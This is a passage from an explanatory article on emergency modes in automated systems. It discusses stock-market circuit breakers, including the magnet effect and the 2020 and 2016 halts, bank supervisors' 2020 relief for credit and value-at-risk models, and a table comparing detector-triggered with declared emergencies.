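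A trading firm's software receives the halt as a declaration from outside, even though the exchanges use a simple detector to trigger it. In the flash crash of 2010, firms that withdrew left the others with more orders to handle. The halt prevents this because every firm stops. The crash did not trigger the market-wide rule then in force, which required a fall of at least 10% in a different index, the Dow Jones. The present thresholds took effect in 2013.

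The rule resets its baseline every day, so, like other moving baselines, it can miss a decline spread over several days. An index that fell 3% a day for ten days would lose 26% of its value without triggering a halt.

Before 2020, the exchanges had halted the whole market under such rules only once, in October 1997. In March 2020 they did so four times, always at the 7% threshold.

| 2020 | Halt began | Day's change in the S&P 500 at the close |
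|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 AM | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 AM | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 AM | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 PM | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped, so the halts did not end the fall on those days. The index never reached the 13% threshold, but nobody knows how far it would have fallen without the halts.

Critics argue that an approaching halt speeds up selling, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to explain how this could happen. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares can't reduce their holdings during a halt, so they sell some beforehand. More pessimistic investors have to buy those shares, and they pay less. So the price falls further than it would without a circuit breaker, and a halt becomes more likely.

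Real markets provide some evidence of this. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004), in *Trading strategies during circuit breakers and extreme market movements*, found that traders on the New York Stock Exchange sped up their trading before the 1997 halt. In January 2016, China introduced rules that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the market reached the second threshold within about a minute of reopening after the pause. Regulators suspended the system after four trading days. The two thresholds were two percentage points apart, compared with six between the first two in the US, so China's failure may reflect that narrow gap more than a problem with halts in general.

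By contrast, a working group of US exchanges and trading firms reported in 2021 that it found no significant magnet effect in March 2020. It concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But some of its members ran the exchanges that had halted, so they had a stake in the result, and four halts provide little data. On 16 March the index crossed the threshold almost as soon as the market opened, so there was almost no trading before the halt to study.

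Evidence of fast selling near a threshold is also hard to interpret. A market that falls 7% in five minutes must be falling quickly at 6%, whether or not a halt is near. A better test would compare such falls with equally steep ones in markets without halts. The magnet effect remains plausible, but the US evidence doesn't show that it was large in 2020. Still, publishing the trigger for an emergency mode gives people a chance to act before it starts, which would be harder if an official decided case by case when to start it.

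### Supervisors' relief for bank models in 2020

Bank supervisors also made declarations in 2020, but theirs changed how banks should interpret their models. Under the international accounting standard IFRS 9, banks set money aside for expected losses on loans, and a missed payment normally raises the estimate. Once lenders offered payment holidays to all kinds of borrowers, a missed payment no longer indicated the same credit risk, which is an example of concept shift. In March 2020, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, told banks not to automatically treat a payment holiday as a sign of default or much higher credit risk.

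The International Accounting Standards Board, which writes the standard, similarly told companies not to apply their existing methods mechanically, and to consider adjusting the results by judgement if their models could not reflect the pandemic. Such adjustments let banks respond months before outcome data arrived. But the lack of data also made the adjustments hard to check, and a bank that wanted to report higher profits had a reason to make them optimistic.

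Supervisors also relaxed the penalties for failed tests of trading models. Banks use these models to estimate value at risk, a daily loss that they should exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors count the days on which losses exceeded the estimate over 250 trading days, and a sound model should have about 2.5 of these exceptions. The capital rules multiply the model's estimate by 3 if there are four exceptions or fewer, and the multiplier rises in steps to 4 at ten exceptions. For a bank with an average value at risk of $10 million, ten exceptions would raise this part of its capital requirement from $30 million to $40 million.

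Ten exceptions would normally be strong evidence against a model, because a sound model would have that many in only about one 250-day period in 4,000 if exceptions were independent. In March 2020, however, huge price movements caused exceptions at many banks within a few weeks. Raising every bank's capital requirement then could have pushed them all to cut back their trading together and made the market worse.

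The PRA let banks offset the increase by reducing another capital requirement, and the European Central Bank lowered a separate multiplier that it controlled. EU legislation then allowed supervisors to disregard exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from faults in the model. These measures removed the penalty, but the exceptions were still a warning that the banks' losses had exceeded their forecasts. The EU's condition is difficult to apply because it is a matter of judgement whether a model fitted to calm years was at fault for underestimating the losses of March 2020.

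Relief for every bank could also protect one whose model was already poor. Supervisors could reduce this risk by comparing banks. If 15 out of 20 had an exception on the same day, the cause was probably the market, but a bank with the only exception on a quiet day should still face the penalty.

This crisis was obvious without a detector, and supervisors could easily reach the banks. The delay came mostly from having to devise the response. The first trading halt was on 9 March. The PRA announced its relief for trading models on 30 March, the European Central Bank announced its own on 16 April, and the EU legislation followed in late June. Rules agreed in advance could have taken effect as soon as supervisors declared an emergency.

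### Comparing the approaches

Emergency declarations are most useful when people can learn something that the system can't measure, but when conditions change faster than people can react, it is most useful to have detectors. A system that uses both can have both advantages, as long as people may also declare an emergency when no detector has raised an alarm.

| | Self-detection | Declaration from outside | Hybrid |
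|---|---|---|---|
| **Shifts covered** | Changes that affect the measured inputs, or outcomes once they arrive | Any change that someone recognises, including concept shift | Both, if people can declare an emergency without waiting for an alert |
| **Delay** | From under a second to months, depending on the signal and the wait for outcomes | Time to recognise the crisis, send the message and carry it out; California's two minutes cover only the company's instruction | Time for the alert, plus time for someone to confirm it and change the rules |
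| **False alarms** | Common with sensitive thresholds or many monitors | Probably rarer, but each can affect a whole fleet or market | Fewer than with an alert alone if someone checks it, though a wrong declaration still spreads |
| **Scope for misuse** | Operators can raise thresholds to save work, and outsiders may be able to manipulate inputs | Forged messages, needlessly large or long restrictions, and relief that protects poor models | Operators can declare an emergency to reduce costly requests for help |
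| **Known failures** | Waymo's vehicles detected dark lights in 2025, but their requests overwhelmed the staff | A dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after a message in 2025; China's trading halts lasted four days | Waymo has reported no results from a later blackout in its filing, so its combination remains unproven |
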